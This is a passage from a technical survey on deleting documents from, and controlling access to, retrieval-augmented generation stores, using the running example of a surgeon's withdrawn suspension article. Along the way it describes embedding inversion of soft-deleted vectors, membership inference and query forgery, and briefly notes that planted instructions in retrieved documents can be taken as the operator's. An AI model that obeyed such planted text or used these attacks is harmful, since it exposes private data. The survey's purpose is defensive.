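Saving the model's output for each passage avoids most of this variation. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) presents a graph system that derives every entry by fixed rules from the saved output of the remaining passages. Deleting 10% of 11,402 passages took 14 seconds, and the resulting graph was identical to one built from the saved output of the passages that were left. LightRAG, an existing system that merges descriptions from several documents, needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours for the same deletion because it had to rewrite every affected description. Of the 17 open-source frameworks Allu reviewed, only five could delete a document, and none came with a test that the result matched a rebuild.

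Allu works for Yellow.ai and developed the system being tested. The design also omits summaries that combine several documents, and Allu did not test questions about a whole collection, for which such summaries are useful.

### Choosing what to delete

Removing a fact may also require deleting entries that don't state it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A reader can still deduce it from the facts that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband.

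Let K be the set of known facts and Ω(K) everything that follows from K under a list of rules. To remove the fact k completely, the operator must delete a set U such that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

where K \ U is what remains of K after deleting U. U is minimal if deleting only part of it would leave k deducible. Here the operator has to delete the target and one of the other two facts, but can choose which. Deleting Wyatt's father preserves the marriage, and deleting the marriage preserves the father. The logic can't settle which loss is more acceptable. In the researchers' data on 100 invented people, their program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the family facts.

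In tests on models that held facts in their weights, four unlearning methods either left the target fact deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. A datastore has a clear advantage because its operator can delete exactly the chosen entries and nothing else, though the operator still has to know which entries to choose.

In practice there is no complete list of rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, note that a reader could infer who runs a company from reports that someone oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs its decisions. No single report proves this, but together they make it likely. They therefore give a strong language model the related facts that remain and have it score how well those facts support the deleted one. Removal succeeds if the score stays below a chosen limit. They applied this test to knowledge removed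 from a model's weights and found that the usual tests overestimated forgetting.

An operator could use the same check on a store, but the check would have to allow for facts already in the weights of the assistant's model. In Wei and colleagues' other example, Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and volcanic activity forms craters, so Mount Fuji is a volcano. Even if the store contains only the sentence about the summit, almost any language model can supply the rest from its weights, which the operator cannot change by deleting entries from the store.

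For the surgeon's suspension, the choice might look like this:

| Scope of deletion | What the operator deletes | What can still reveal the suspension | Legitimate knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article | Its chunks and exact copies | Digests, other newspapers, indirect clues | None |
| The article and its derivatives | Also summaries and graph entries that depend on it | Other newspapers, indirect clues | Other news in the same digests, unless the operator can edit single sentences |
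| The fact | Every passage that states it in any wording | Indirect clues | Other newspapers' reports, which their publishers have not withdrawn |
| The fact and its clues | Also the staff rota and the notice about cancelled operations | Any clue the operator missed | Information that patients and staff need |

The publisher's request concerns its own text, so deleting the article and its derivatives may be enough. The surgeon would care about the fact itself, and deleting every clue to it would make the assistant useless for routine questions about the hospital. Even then, the operator couldn't be sure of having found them all.

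Raeesi and Roed suggest automating part of the decision by also deleting every entry whose embedding is within a certain distance of the deleted one. This might remove the entry about the seat of government. But any distance wide enough to catch reworded facts may also remove true facts that nobody asked to withdraw. In one of their examples, they deleted the capital of the United States from a Collision database, and the search then returned the country's largest city, so that unrelated entry was very close to the deleted one. If such neighbours stay in the store, however, the assistant may name New York as the capital.

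### Adding entries to make a model withhold knowledge

An operator can also add entries to a store, rather than delete them, to stop a model from revealing what its weights already know. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. Each new entry combines a description of the subject, so that the search will find the entry when a user asks about it, with an instruction to keep the subject confidential.

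If the company's model had learned about the suspension in training, the operator could add an entry that describes the surgeon, the hospital and the disciplinary case, followed by an instruction not to discuss them. When a user asks about the case, the system retrieves this entry and places it before the question. If the model follows the instruction, it declines to answer. The method needs no access to the weights, and Wang and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-4o and Gemini.

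Wang and colleagues call this "behavioral unlearning" because it changes only the model's answers. The weights still hold the suspension, so L stays the same. If someone deletes the new entry or switches retrieval off, the model can answer again. They assume that ordinary users can't bypass the retrieval system, and they present the method as a complement to other forms of unlearning. An operator who shares the weights also shares the hidden knowledge.

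The search also has to recognise every question whose answer could reveal the secret. A user might ask why the hospital cancelled so many operations in May, without mentioning a surgeon or a disciplinary case. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, CURE, that addresses this by checking the answer as well as the question. The model writes a draft, and CURE uses both the question and the draft to search a list of forbidden facts. A small set of added weights is trained to detect whether the draft reveals any of the retrieved facts and to rewrite it if it does. The operator can add a new fact to the list without further training.

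On indirect questions about TOFU's invented authors, CURE reduced leakage by 69.2% compared with the original model, leaving almost a third of it. A method that changes the model's weights reduced leakage by 6.7%, and one that screens questions reduced it by 11.2%. The list of forbidden facts also creates a new risk, because it puts everything the operator wants to keep secret in one searchable place.

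## What deletion leaves in the index and on disk

Soft deletion may leave the surgeon's article in the database's files even when searches no longer return any of its chunks. Its vectors often stay because they are hard to remove from the most common type of index.

### How HNSW builds and searches its graph

Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, introduced HNSW, the layered graph that directs a search towards nearby vectors. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random selection from the layer below. When a vector arrives, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates the vector's highest layer:

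l = ⌊−ln(u) · m_L⌋

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and m_L is a setting. If m_L is 0.36, about one vector in 16 reaches the first layer above the bottom, and about one in 256 reaches the second.

In each upper layer, a search repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query, and goes down one layer when no neighbour is closer than the current vector. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far and explores their neighbours until no unexplored candidate is closer to the query than the farthest vector on the list.

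The program links a new vector to its close neighbours in both directions. Each vector can have only a limited number of links, so if a neighbour exceeds the limit, the program removes one of its links. For example, a report on the hospital's budget might lose its link to a staff notice when the surgeon's article is added, and deleting the article does not restore that link.

### Why removal is expensive

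Dropping links also leaves many of them pointing in one direction only. Wu, Jin and colleagues explain in *MERIT* (2026) that each vector in such an index stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones. To remove the article's vector cleanly, a program has to find every vector that links to it. Storing incoming links too would double the space links take up, and searching for them takes time. In one of their tests, three existing methods took between 2 and 14 times as long to delete a vector as the underlying index took to insert one.

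Many systems therefore use soft deletion, which can also make searches more accurate than removal. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes an experiment that deleted 80% of the vectors in several HNSW graphs. Recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search finds, ended about 5 to 10 percentage points lower with a new method that removed vectors and repaired the graph than with soft deletion, although the new method's searches were much faster.

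Wu and colleagues warn, however, that soft-deleted vectors accumulate and reduce both speed and recall. Their method, MERIT, links some of the deleted vector's neighbours to each other and makes searches ignore any old links it missed. They report that deletion with MERIT takes about as long as insertion. This keeps the index working well, but it isn't designed to restore the links that other vectors dropped.

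### Reading deleted vectors from disk

For *Ghost Vectors*, researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems and marked 500 for deletion.

| System | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | They read all 500 deleted vectors from the index, practically unchanged | Direct |
| FAISS, HNSW index | They read all 5,000 vectors, including the 500 | Direct, but this index has no delete function, so nothing had tried to remove them |
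| Weaviate | Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes | Indirect, because they could not read the vectors from its files |

They then used an inversion model, a network trained to reconstruct text from its embedding. They measured success mainly by ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Deleted text | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
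|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Not reported |
| 98 biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, no dates of birth |
| 100 real intensive-care records | Below 0.01 | Almost nothing |

A score of about 0.2 is low, but it still shows a leak, because the model scored only about 0.07 when the researchers added enough noise to erase almost all of the original Wikipedia vectors. It scored above zero even then because any fluent text shares some common words with the original. The model also recovered at least one name or place from nine of 50 deleted biographies whose names and places appeared in no remaining record. Recovering the surgeon's name and the word "suspended" would be enough to reveal the suspension.

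The inversion model did badly on the intensive-care notes because it had been trained on Wikipedia-like text. Its score rose to 0.232 after further training on clinical text and a change in how it generated output, but only for the records the researchers retained. The vectors were intact throughout, so a better inversion model could recover more from the same files later.

The paper also claims that an attacker doesn't need to know which encoder produced the vectors, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used three other encoders to check whether the reconstructed text resembled the original. This doesn't test whether text can be reconstructed from those encoders' vectors. When they tried the inversion model on OpenAI embeddings, it scored only 0.020.

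Compressing the vectors, as many large stores do, doesn't prevent inversion either. Reducing each number to 8 bits preserved 93% of the ROUGE-L score, and a stronger compression method preserved 78%.

All of this requires access to raw storage, for example through an administrator's account, a badly configured cloud folder or a stolen backup. Someone who only asks the assistant questions can't read the vectors. A person with access to the disk may also find the article's text there, which is much easier to use, so inversion matters most when the operator has erased the text but forgotten to erase the vectors.

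### What the vendors' tools remove

In a ChromaDB issue report, a developer who posts as tazarov explains that the index grows without limit by design, because removing vectors from the graph takes a lot of computation. The underlying library can let a new vector take a deleted one's place, as *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes, but Chroma leaves this option off by default, according to the issue report. Even with the option on, a deleted vector stays until a new one replaces it.

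An operator can instead rebuild the index from the active vectors. Chroma Cookbook's *Performance Tips* recommends doing this periodically to save space and keep searches fast and accurate. *Ghost Vectors* reports an inversion score of 0.207 both with and without a rebuild, but that result is for someone who copied the old file before the rebuild, so it doesn't show that the new index contains the deleted vectors.

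Chroma also writes each request to a log before updating the index. According to Chroma Cookbook's *Write-ahead Log (WAL) Pruning*, version 0.4.22 kept this log forever. Chroma's *Vacuum* describes a command that shrinks the database and, after an upgrade from a version older than 0.5.6, turns on continuous log pruning. An old installation may therefore still have the article in its log even after a rebuild has removed it from the index.

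According to Weaviate's *Vector index* documentation, the system cleans up tombstones, the markers for deleted objects, every 300 seconds by default. The growth in disk use could therefore have been temporary, since deletion first adds markers and the system frees space later. But cleanup doesn't always free space promptly. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user posted a log showing the removal of 162,375 tombstones and complained that disk use never fell. The documentation doesn't guarantee that cleanup overwrites the deleted data, so we can't tell from disk use whether the vectors survive.

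### Destroying the key instead of the data

If the operator encrypts the vectors, destroying the key makes them unreadable wherever the encrypted copies are. The method in *Ghost Vectors* uses AES-256, a standard cipher, to calculate

C = V ⊕ S(k)

V is the vector written as bits, and S(k) is a stream of random-looking bits that the cipher generates from the key k and a counter. The operation ⊕ flips each bit of V where the stream has a 1, so applying the same stream again restores V. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys, far too many to try. If the cipher is secure and every copy of the key is gone, the ciphertext C reveals nothing useful about the text, even with a better inversion model.

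The protection fails if the key survives in a backup of the key store, in the computer's memory or on disk. According to the paper, deleting a row in SQLite, a widely used database, doesn't overwrite its contents, so a "deleted" key may still be recoverable. The researchers recommend keeping keys in separate, protected hardware. Their system also signs a record of each deletion, but the signature only shows that the operator reported destroying the key, not that nobody kept a copy.

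Their design encrypts a user's vectors only when that user requests deletion, so vectors in earlier backups are unencrypted. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who copied those vectors can still invert them. To make backups unreadable by destroying a key, an operator has to encrypt the data before the first backup and store the key elsewhere. Withdrawing one article without losing the publisher's others also requires a separate key for each article.

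Encrypting the vectors doesn't repair the graph, so the operator still needs to rebuild the index. In the paper's test, leaving the encrypted vectors in the index reduced recall from 100% to 90.4% because searches encountered meaningless numbers.

### Testing the "ghost echoes" claim

Mukkuzhi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Ghost Vectors*, claim that a deleted record can leave a measurable influence on later results, even for someone who can only send queries. They put 500 invented personal records into ChromaDB and found queries for which a chosen record ranked first. They then deleted that record and repeated the query. Their main measure is the distance between the average vector of the top five results before deletion, μ_pre, and after it, μ_post:

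Δ = ‖μ_pre − μ_post‖

Deleting a record from the top five gave a median of 0.1522, while deleting a similar record from outside the top five gave 0.0412. The value was larger for the top-five record in 53 of 54 comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the deleted record was still affecting the search.

But this measure changes even if deletion is perfect. Call the first result x and the other four a, b, c and d. After x is gone, the search returns a, b, c, d and the next-best record, n. The four shared vectors cancel, which leaves

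Δ = ‖x − n‖ / 5

This value is zero only if the replacement has the same vector as the deleted record. For vectors of length 1, a value of 0.1522 means a cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. That similarity is plausible for two short records of the same kind.

The paper's own worked example shows the problem. It has three results, and deletion replaces the vector (0.9, 0.2) with (0.5, 0.6). The drift is

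√(0.4² + 0.4²) / 3 ≈ 0.19

Mukkuzhi and colleagues attribute this to links that the deleted record left behind, but the replacement accounts for all of it.

The comparison with a record outside the top five doesn't solve this, because deleting such a record leaves no gap in the top five. If the search always found the true nearest neighbours, the drift would be zero, so the reported 0.0412 is harder to explain than the main result. It might come from searches taking a different path through the graph, but it doesn't show that the results differ from those of an index that never held the record.

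Rebuilding the whole index without the deleted records left the drift unchanged at 0.1522, as expected if replacement caused it. If old links had caused it, the drift should have fallen, because the new graph never contained them. The researchers also report that their own repair method reduced the drift to 0.0012. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because repairing links doesn't return the deleted record to the results or make its replacement nearly identical to it.

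A proper test would compare indexes built with every record, from which the target is then deleted, with indexes that never contained the target. Researchers would need to build many of each, because HNSW assigns layers at random and two indexes of the same records can differ. If query results differed more between the two groups than within the second group, the target would still have an influence after deletion. Otherwise, the system would meet the standard of influence removal for those queries.

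The missing comparison also affects a result in *Ghost Vectors*, which reports that 95% of neighbour sets differed between soft deletion and true deletion. The researchers didn't measure how much the sets differ between two ordinary builds.

Deleted records probably do have some influence on search results, because inserting a record can make its neighbours drop links, but neither experiment shows how much. An operator can avoid this influence by comparing each query with every stored vector, since the results then depend only on the query and the remaining records. This is practical for small collections, for which Weaviate recommends its graph-free flat index.

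### Copies outside the index

Even after operators build a new index, the article remains in the source folder, the assistant's caches and the logs of past answers. Maintenance can also create new copies. Chroma Cookbook's *Rebuilding Chroma DB* tells operators to back up their data before a rebuild, and that backup contains whatever the old index held. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* warns that in its database, old index files remain beside the new ones until the operator runs a further clean-up.

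Replicas, the duplicate databases that keep a service running when one machine fails, need the same treatment as the original. Backups are harder to edit, so an operator may have to wait for them to expire. Until then, restoring one would bring the article back. The operator can keep a separate list of deleted identifiers, which shouldn't include the text itself, and use it to repeat the deletions before the restored system goes into use.

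The operator can't recall a store that others have already downloaded. If the company gave its news store to a hospital for offline use, it can ask the hospital to delete the article, but it can't delete the hospital's copy itself. Encrypting each article and supplying keys only when needed would give the company more control, provided the hospital never saved a key or the decrypted text.

### A deletion procedure

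The order of these steps matters because a rebuild may need data that a later step removes. For instance, the Chroma method that deletes the index directory needs a complete log to create a new one, so the operator has to rebuild before pruning the log.

| Step | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| 1. List the article's chunks, copies and derived entries, and stop the ingestion program from adding them again | What the deletion has to cover; everything is still there |
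| 2. Delete the listed entries, clear the caches and check that searches no longer return them | The assistant no longer returns these entries, though searches may still compare queries with their vectors |
| 3. Build a new index from the remaining records and switch to it | Access removal, and influence removal if no derived entries remain and neither the language model nor the encoder trained on the article |
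| 4. Delete the source file, the old index, the relevant logs and any backup made for the rebuild, then compact the database | No ordinary file on the live system contains the article, though the disk may still hold its data until something overwrites it |
| 5. Repeat the work on replicas, overwrite or destroy freed storage, and let old backups expire or destroy their keys | Physical erasure of the copies the operator controls, once the last backup or key is gone |
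| 6. Ask everyone who received the store to delete the article | That they received the request; only they can carry it out |

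## Controlling who can retrieve what

Deleting an entry removes it for everyone, but often only some users should lose access. Suppose the publisher withdraws the article about the surgeon from general use but lets the company's lawyers keep it while they deal with a complaint. The article stays in the datastore, and the assistant can still quote it to a lawyer. But a recruiter who asks whether the surgeon was ever suspended should get the answer the assistant would give if the datastore had never held the article.

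For the recruiter, this means access removal and ideally influence removal. It can't mean physical erasure, because the text is still there. Let D be the store and D_u the entries that user u may read. The strict requirement is that, for any question q,

p(answer | q, u, D) = p(answer | q, u, D_u)

If this holds, nothing outside D_u can change what the user sees. Removing forbidden entries from the search results comes close to this standard but may not meet it. For example, BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and it may calculate rarity from the whole store, including documents the user can't read.

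### One query, step by step

| Step | What the system should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Establish who is asking from the sign-in | It believes a claim in the question, such as "I work in legal" |
| 2. Permissions | Look up which entries this user may read | It uses an outdated permission list |
| 3. Search | Find the closest permitted entries | Forbidden entries fill the results |
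| 4. Passages | Check each passage against the current permissions | A chunk or digest lacks the restrictions of its source |
| 5. Prompt | Place the permitted passages before the question | Another program adds text that nobody checked |
| 6. Answer | Generate a reply from the prompt | The reply quotes more than the licence allows |
| 7. Log | Save the exchange under the same restrictions | People who can't read the article can read the log |

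Step 4 depends on labels that the ingestion program attached earlier. Every chunk needs the same permissions as its document. A digest of the withdrawn article and a public report should be open only to people who may read both.

The check has to come before step 5, because if the article never enters the prompt, the model can't repeat it from there, however the recruiter words the question. Putting the article into everyone's prompt and telling the model not to reveal it to recruiters is not access control, since the model still processes the article and the instruction only makes disclosure less likely. If the model complied 99.9% of the time and recruiters asked 10,000 questions about the article, it would still disclose the content about ten times. Even a refusal such as "I can't discuss the suspension" confirms that there was one.

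Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that checking a user's role before the search isn't enough either. A model can combine harmless passages into a sensitive conclusion, and a document with few restrictions may contain planted instructions that the model treats as its operator's. They describe a design that adds a check between the search and the model to verify permissions again and remove names or other details the user isn't allowed to see. This limits direct disclosure, but the user may still identify the surgeon from the remaining details.

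### Three ways to filter a search

The simplest method searches the whole store and then discards forbidden results. Suppose the recruiter may read 5% of the entries, and permissions are unrelated to relevance. A top-10 search then yields on average

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

permitted results, and the chance of getting none is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To get ten permitted results on average, the system needs 10 / 0.05 = 200 candidates. Even with 200, about 45% of searches would produce fewer than ten. With 300, this falls to about one search in fifteen.

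In practice, permissions and relevance are often related. Recruiters mostly ask about recruitment and are allowed to read most documents on that subject, so the search can retrieve fewer entries and still find enough that they can open. But if a recruiter asks about disciplinary cases, the nearest 200 entries might all be files they can't open.

A second method checks permissions during the search. In an HNSW graph, a search that skips forbidden vectors may lose the only links to permitted ones. The search can instead pass through forbidden vectors without returning them, which keeps the links, but then it spends most of its time on vectors the user will never see.

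The third method builds a separate index for each role, containing only the entries that role may read. Searches are fast and need no filter, but an entry shared by eight roles has to be stored eight times. To delete a shared article, the operator must also remove it from all eight indexes. If they miss one, the role that uses that index can still retrieve the article.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measured these trade-offs. They fitted a formula for the relative cost of an HNSW search:

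C = 0.0821 · log₂ n + 0.1159 · w + 2.311

Here n is the number of vectors in the index and w is the number of candidates the search keeps. When an index contains forbidden vectors, w is multiplied by the inflation factor, which is n divided by the number of vectors the user may read, rounded up.

For the recruiter, that factor is 20. In a shared index of a million vectors, a normal list of 100 candidates grows to 2,000, and the search time is about 1.6 + 231.8 + 2.3 ≈ 236. For a separate index of the 50,000 permitted vectors, the search time is about 1.3 + 11.6 + 2.3 ≈ 15. The shared index therefore takes more than 15 times as long to search, almost entirely because of the longer list.

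### Access-aware indexing

Han and colleagues looked for a compromise between one shared index and one per role. Their program first groups entries into blocks, so that all the entries in a block have exactly the same permitted roles. For example, an article open only to lawyers and editors goes into the lawyers-and-editors block.

The program then copies or merges blocks to reduce the number that each role has to search. Copying the lawyers-and-editors block into the lawyers' own block uses more storage but shows lawyers nothing forbidden. Merging two blocks needs no extra storage, but some roles then have to search among entries they aren't allowed to read. The operator sets a storage limit, and the program chooses the changes that save the most search time for the space they use. The system scans blocks smaller than about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors and uses an HNSW index for larger ones.

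For each query, the system first searches the blocks that contain only permitted entries. It then uses the distance of the tenth-best result as a limit, and extends its search in a mixed block only if that block might contain entries closer than this limit. Extending the search was unnecessary in at least 68% of cases.

The researchers tested VEDA, a thorough version, and EffVEDA, which is faster to build. The table shows results for a million image vectors with 82 roles and about 212,000 vectors of Amazon book reviews with 64 roles. ACORN is an earlier method that filters during the search. One of its variants gives each vector more links, and the other also searches the neighbours of neighbours. Recall here counts only the ten nearest permitted vectors.

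| Method | Stored vectors per original | Image queries per second | Review queries per second | Recall on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 1 | 24 | 33 | As low as 90–93% |
| ACORN, neighbours of neighbours | About 1 | 2,118 | 1,301 | Below 40% |
| ACORN, more links | About 1 | 1,290 | 1,502 | 94–97% |
| VEDA | 1.1 | 2,024 | 3,158 | At least 99% |
| EffVEDA | 1.1 | 1,913 | 3,089 | At least 99% |
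| One index per role | 11.4 for images, 15.1 for reviews | 5,766 | 3,050 | At least 99% |

On the reviews, VEDA was as fast as separate indexes and used less than a tenth of their storage. On the images, it ran at about a third of their speed. EffVEDA was almost as fast as VEDA and took 39 seconds to build for the images, compared with 709.

The shared index looks worse here than it would in many companies because every role sent the same number of queries, including one that could read only about 42 of the million images. For such a role, a plain scan of the permitted entries would be much faster than any search of the shared index. When roles with more data sent more queries, the shared index handled 89 image queries per second, VEDA handled 1,462, and the ACORN variant with more links handled 1,636. The permissions were also artificial, generated from a benchmark of company roles.

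If a user's combined roles cover more than 80% of the collection, Han and colleagues instead send the query to an additional shared index, because few results need discarding. Keeping that index roughly doubles the storage.

To revoke one role's access to an entry, the program moves the entry to the block for the remaining roles. If recruiters lose access to an article that lawyers, editors and recruiters could read, the article moves to the lawyers-and-editors block, and only the indexes affected by the move have to change. HNSW indexes use soft deletion, so the vector may stay in the old index's files. The paper sketches this procedure but does not test it, and lists permission changes as future work.

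The design also makes the final check in step 4 more important, because the system doesn't filter results from blocks in which everything is supposed to be permitted. If the recruiter loses access at noon and the program doesn't move the article until 12:05, an unfiltered search in between can still return it.

### What permitted questions can reveal

Even if every permission is correct, answers can disclose more than the operator intended. For example, a licence may let the assistant use an article to answer questions but not reproduce its full text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls content "protected knowledge" if it may support an answer but a policy limits how much of it the answer may reveal. Limiting each answer separately isn't enough, because with a maximum of 50 quoted words per answer, twelve answers could reproduce a 600-word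 article. The system would have to count the words it has quoted from the article to each user across all their conversations, and even then users could combine their answers.

**Private text in kNN-LM.** Huang, Gupta and colleagues studied this risk early, in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023). They gave kNN-LM a private datastore of Enron emails and tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses, web links and other text from the emails. kNN-LM leaked more from its private store than dense models did.

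The formula for kNN-LM helps explain why. Suppose the next token is a digit of a private phone number. The model alone gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, while the nearest stored context gives the right digit a probability of almost 1. If the store has a weight of 0.25, the right digit gets a combined probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33, and each of the others gets about 0.075. A system that always picks the most likely token can therefore write out the whole number, one digit at a time.

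When the researchers removed recognisable personal details from the store, this targeted leakage disappeared. Using different encoders for the stored text and the queries gave a better balance between privacy and prediction. Private text that has no recognisable form, such as a rumour about a colleague, was harder to protect. Mixing public text into the store and the encoder's training data helped only modestly.

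The presence of a document in the store can itself be secret. If the store holds only disciplinary files, anyone who learns that it has a file on a surgeon knows that the surgeon faced proceedings. An attacker can try to learn this through membership inference, for instance by checking whether the assistant's answers contain details that only the file could supply.

One answer may be weak evidence, but several can be strong. Suppose a certain kind of answer appears 80% of the time if the file exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and the surgeon has a 1% chance of having a file. After one such answer, the probability that he has one is

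(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

After three independent answers of this kind, it is about 84%. A filter that judges each question separately could miss the pattern.

Permissions prevent this kind of inference about files that a user may not retrieve, provided the system treats a forbidden file exactly like a missing one. The message "You do not have permission to view this file" would reveal that the file exists. The same kind of inference can also help people check what a company holds about them. Xu and colleagues describe a method, S-RAG, that tests whether a person's data is in a system's index using only the system's answers. Someone could run such a test after a deletion, but a positive result might come from another copy of the data or from the model's weights.

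In a knowledge graph, a search can start from a permitted entry and follow links to a forbidden one, and checking only the final results may miss this. Suppose the recruiter may read the surgeon's staff page and an anonymous patient complaint, but not the disciplinary file that connects them. If the search passes through the file and returns the other two documents together, it reveals the connection without returning anything forbidden. Xu and colleagues describe a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions at every link. The links also need their own permissions, because the program may have derived a link between two public entries from a private document.

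### The state of present defences

Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks and 56 mainly present defences. Of the 64 attacks, 31 aim at an overall effect, such as recovering as much of an unknown store as possible through repeated questions. Only two of the defences address such threats. One creates an artificial version of the private collection, and the other tracks disclosures over a series of questions. Xu and colleagues also found that researchers rarely test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

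*SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation, found that researchers had studied removing personal details from text much more than keeping documents from unauthorised staff. It scores the maturity of each defence from 0 to 1, according to how many papers published code, tested more than one dataset and discussed running costs. Access control for vector databases scored 0.17, although eight papers proposed it. The score measures published research, so it doesn't show how well commercial databases enforce permissions. The review also found very few tests on live systems and no experiments that combined defences at several stages.

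### Transformed embeddings

The filters described so far assume that the company trusts whoever runs its vector database. An outside provider can copy the embeddings and try to rebuild the text, as with the deleted vectors discussed earlier. Some systems therefore transform the embeddings with a secret key before sending them, using a different key for each access policy.

One such transformation rotates the vectors. If R is the rotation, e a stored embedding and q a query embedding, then

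(Re) · (Rq) = e · q

so the search ranks results as before. Vectors under different random rotations usually have similarities close to zero, and a recruiter's query seldom comes close to a lawyer's document.

Another transformation adds coordinates that mark the policy. Suppose each mark has length M and marks for different policies are at right angles. For a document embedding e and a query embedding q, both of length 1, the similarity is then (e · q + M²) / (1 + M²) if they share a policy and at most 1 / (1 + M²) if they don't. Since e · q is at least −1, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2. With M = 2, permitted documents score between 0.6 and 1, and forbidden ones score at most 0.2.

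In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods on medical questions and answers under nine policies. Trans-RAG rotates and distorts the vectors, key-parametrised augmentation adds a mark, and DCPE encrypts the vectors while approximately preserving which are closer. With no access control, 86% of the retrieved chunks were unauthorised, and every query returned at least one. All three methods reduced unauthorised retrieval to zero.

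The researchers then counted how many pairs of original and transformed embeddings a user would need to undo the transformation, or to imitate it well enough to search under someone else's policy. In both cases, success meant reproducing at least 80% of the correct top ten results. The ranges cover encoders with 384 to 1,024 dimensions.

| Method | Top-10 results kept after transformation | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge a query |
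|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 91–95% | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Key-parametrised augmentation | 100% | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| DCPE | 96–97% | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

A few hundred pairs are enough partly because most of the variation between embeddings lies in relatively few directions. For the largest encoder, 291 of the 1,024 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

These attacks require a lot of access, since the user must cooperate with the provider to get pairs for the target policy and must be able to send forged queries directly to the database. With much less access, and without any pairs or keys, the provider could sort almost all documents by policy by grouping similar vectors. Sorting them this way was impossible with untransformed embeddings, so the transformation that keeps the groups apart in searches also reveals to the provider which documents belong together.

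An ordinary permission filter found the relevant permitted documents just as often, with 44% recall in both cases. The reason to do the extra work of transforming the vectors is therefore to hide them from the provider, but that protection is also the method's weak point. The company still needs a trusted server to hold the keys and transform every query. Nouyep and colleagues suggest authenticating queries and changing keys periodically, but a new key means recomputing every vector under that policy.

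Homomorphic encryption is a stronger alternative, because it lets the provider calculate similarities between vectors without decrypting them. Xu and colleagues caution that such protections often make retrieval slower or less accurate. Encryption also doesn't determine who may read an answer, so the company still needs permissions.

### Differential privacy for retrieval

Operators can also apply differential privacy to retrieval. The inequality given earlier for approximate unlearning applies here to answers from the same store with and without the surgeon's article. Apart from the small allowance δ, the article can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A system usually achieves this by adding random noise to its choice of passages or words.

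The drawback is clearest for facts that occur in only one document. Suppose the assistant answers "Geneva" with a probability of 0.05 without the article. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding the article can raise this to at most 0.05 × e ≈ 0.14, so the assistant can't reliably give the answer, even to a lawyer who is allowed to read the article. The method is better suited to questions that draw on many documents, such as how often hospitals suspend surgeons.

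Protection also weakens when the store holds copies of an article or users ask more questions. With three copies, the combined limit is e^(3ε), which at ε = 1 is about 20 instead of 2.7. Under the simplest accounting, which adds the ε of each question, ten questions at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. An operator can avoid this accumulation across questions by using differential privacy once, to create an artificial collection, and searching only that. Xu and colleagues list one such system, DP-SynRAG. But the artificial collection can't be relied on to preserve a fact found in only one article, because the same limit applies when the system creates the collection.

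Researchers have published little about the running costs. Of the five papers that *SoK* lists on differential privacy for the stored text, three implemented a method, and none considered its cost or delay.

### Cached answers and agent memory

A permission change applies to the datastore, but earlier answers may be stored elsewhere. Suppose a lawyer asks about the surgeon and the system caches the reply. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, a recruiter who asks the same thing gets the lawyer's answer without any search or permission check. *SoK* warns that logs, conversation histories and cached outputs can expose sensitive answers in this way.

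A safer cache records which passages were in the prompt for each answer. Before reusing an answer, the system checks that the user asking is currently allowed to read all of those passages. This also handles permissions that change after the answer is cached. If the recruiter loses access at noon, the check fails in the afternoon, and the system generates a new answer from what the recruiter may still read.

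Conversations need the same check. An assistant typically resends the earlier messages to the model with each new question, so a passage retrieved in the morning can still be in the prompt in the afternoon. The system has to remove that passage and any earlier answers based on it, or start a new conversation.

An agent with long-term memory is harder to control because it may have saved only a summary of an article, such as "avoid this surgeon for the June project". Unless the memory records its sources, a permission check can't connect the summary with the article. The agent may then keep acting on the article without quoting it. If several employees share the agent, one person's permitted question can influence another's results.

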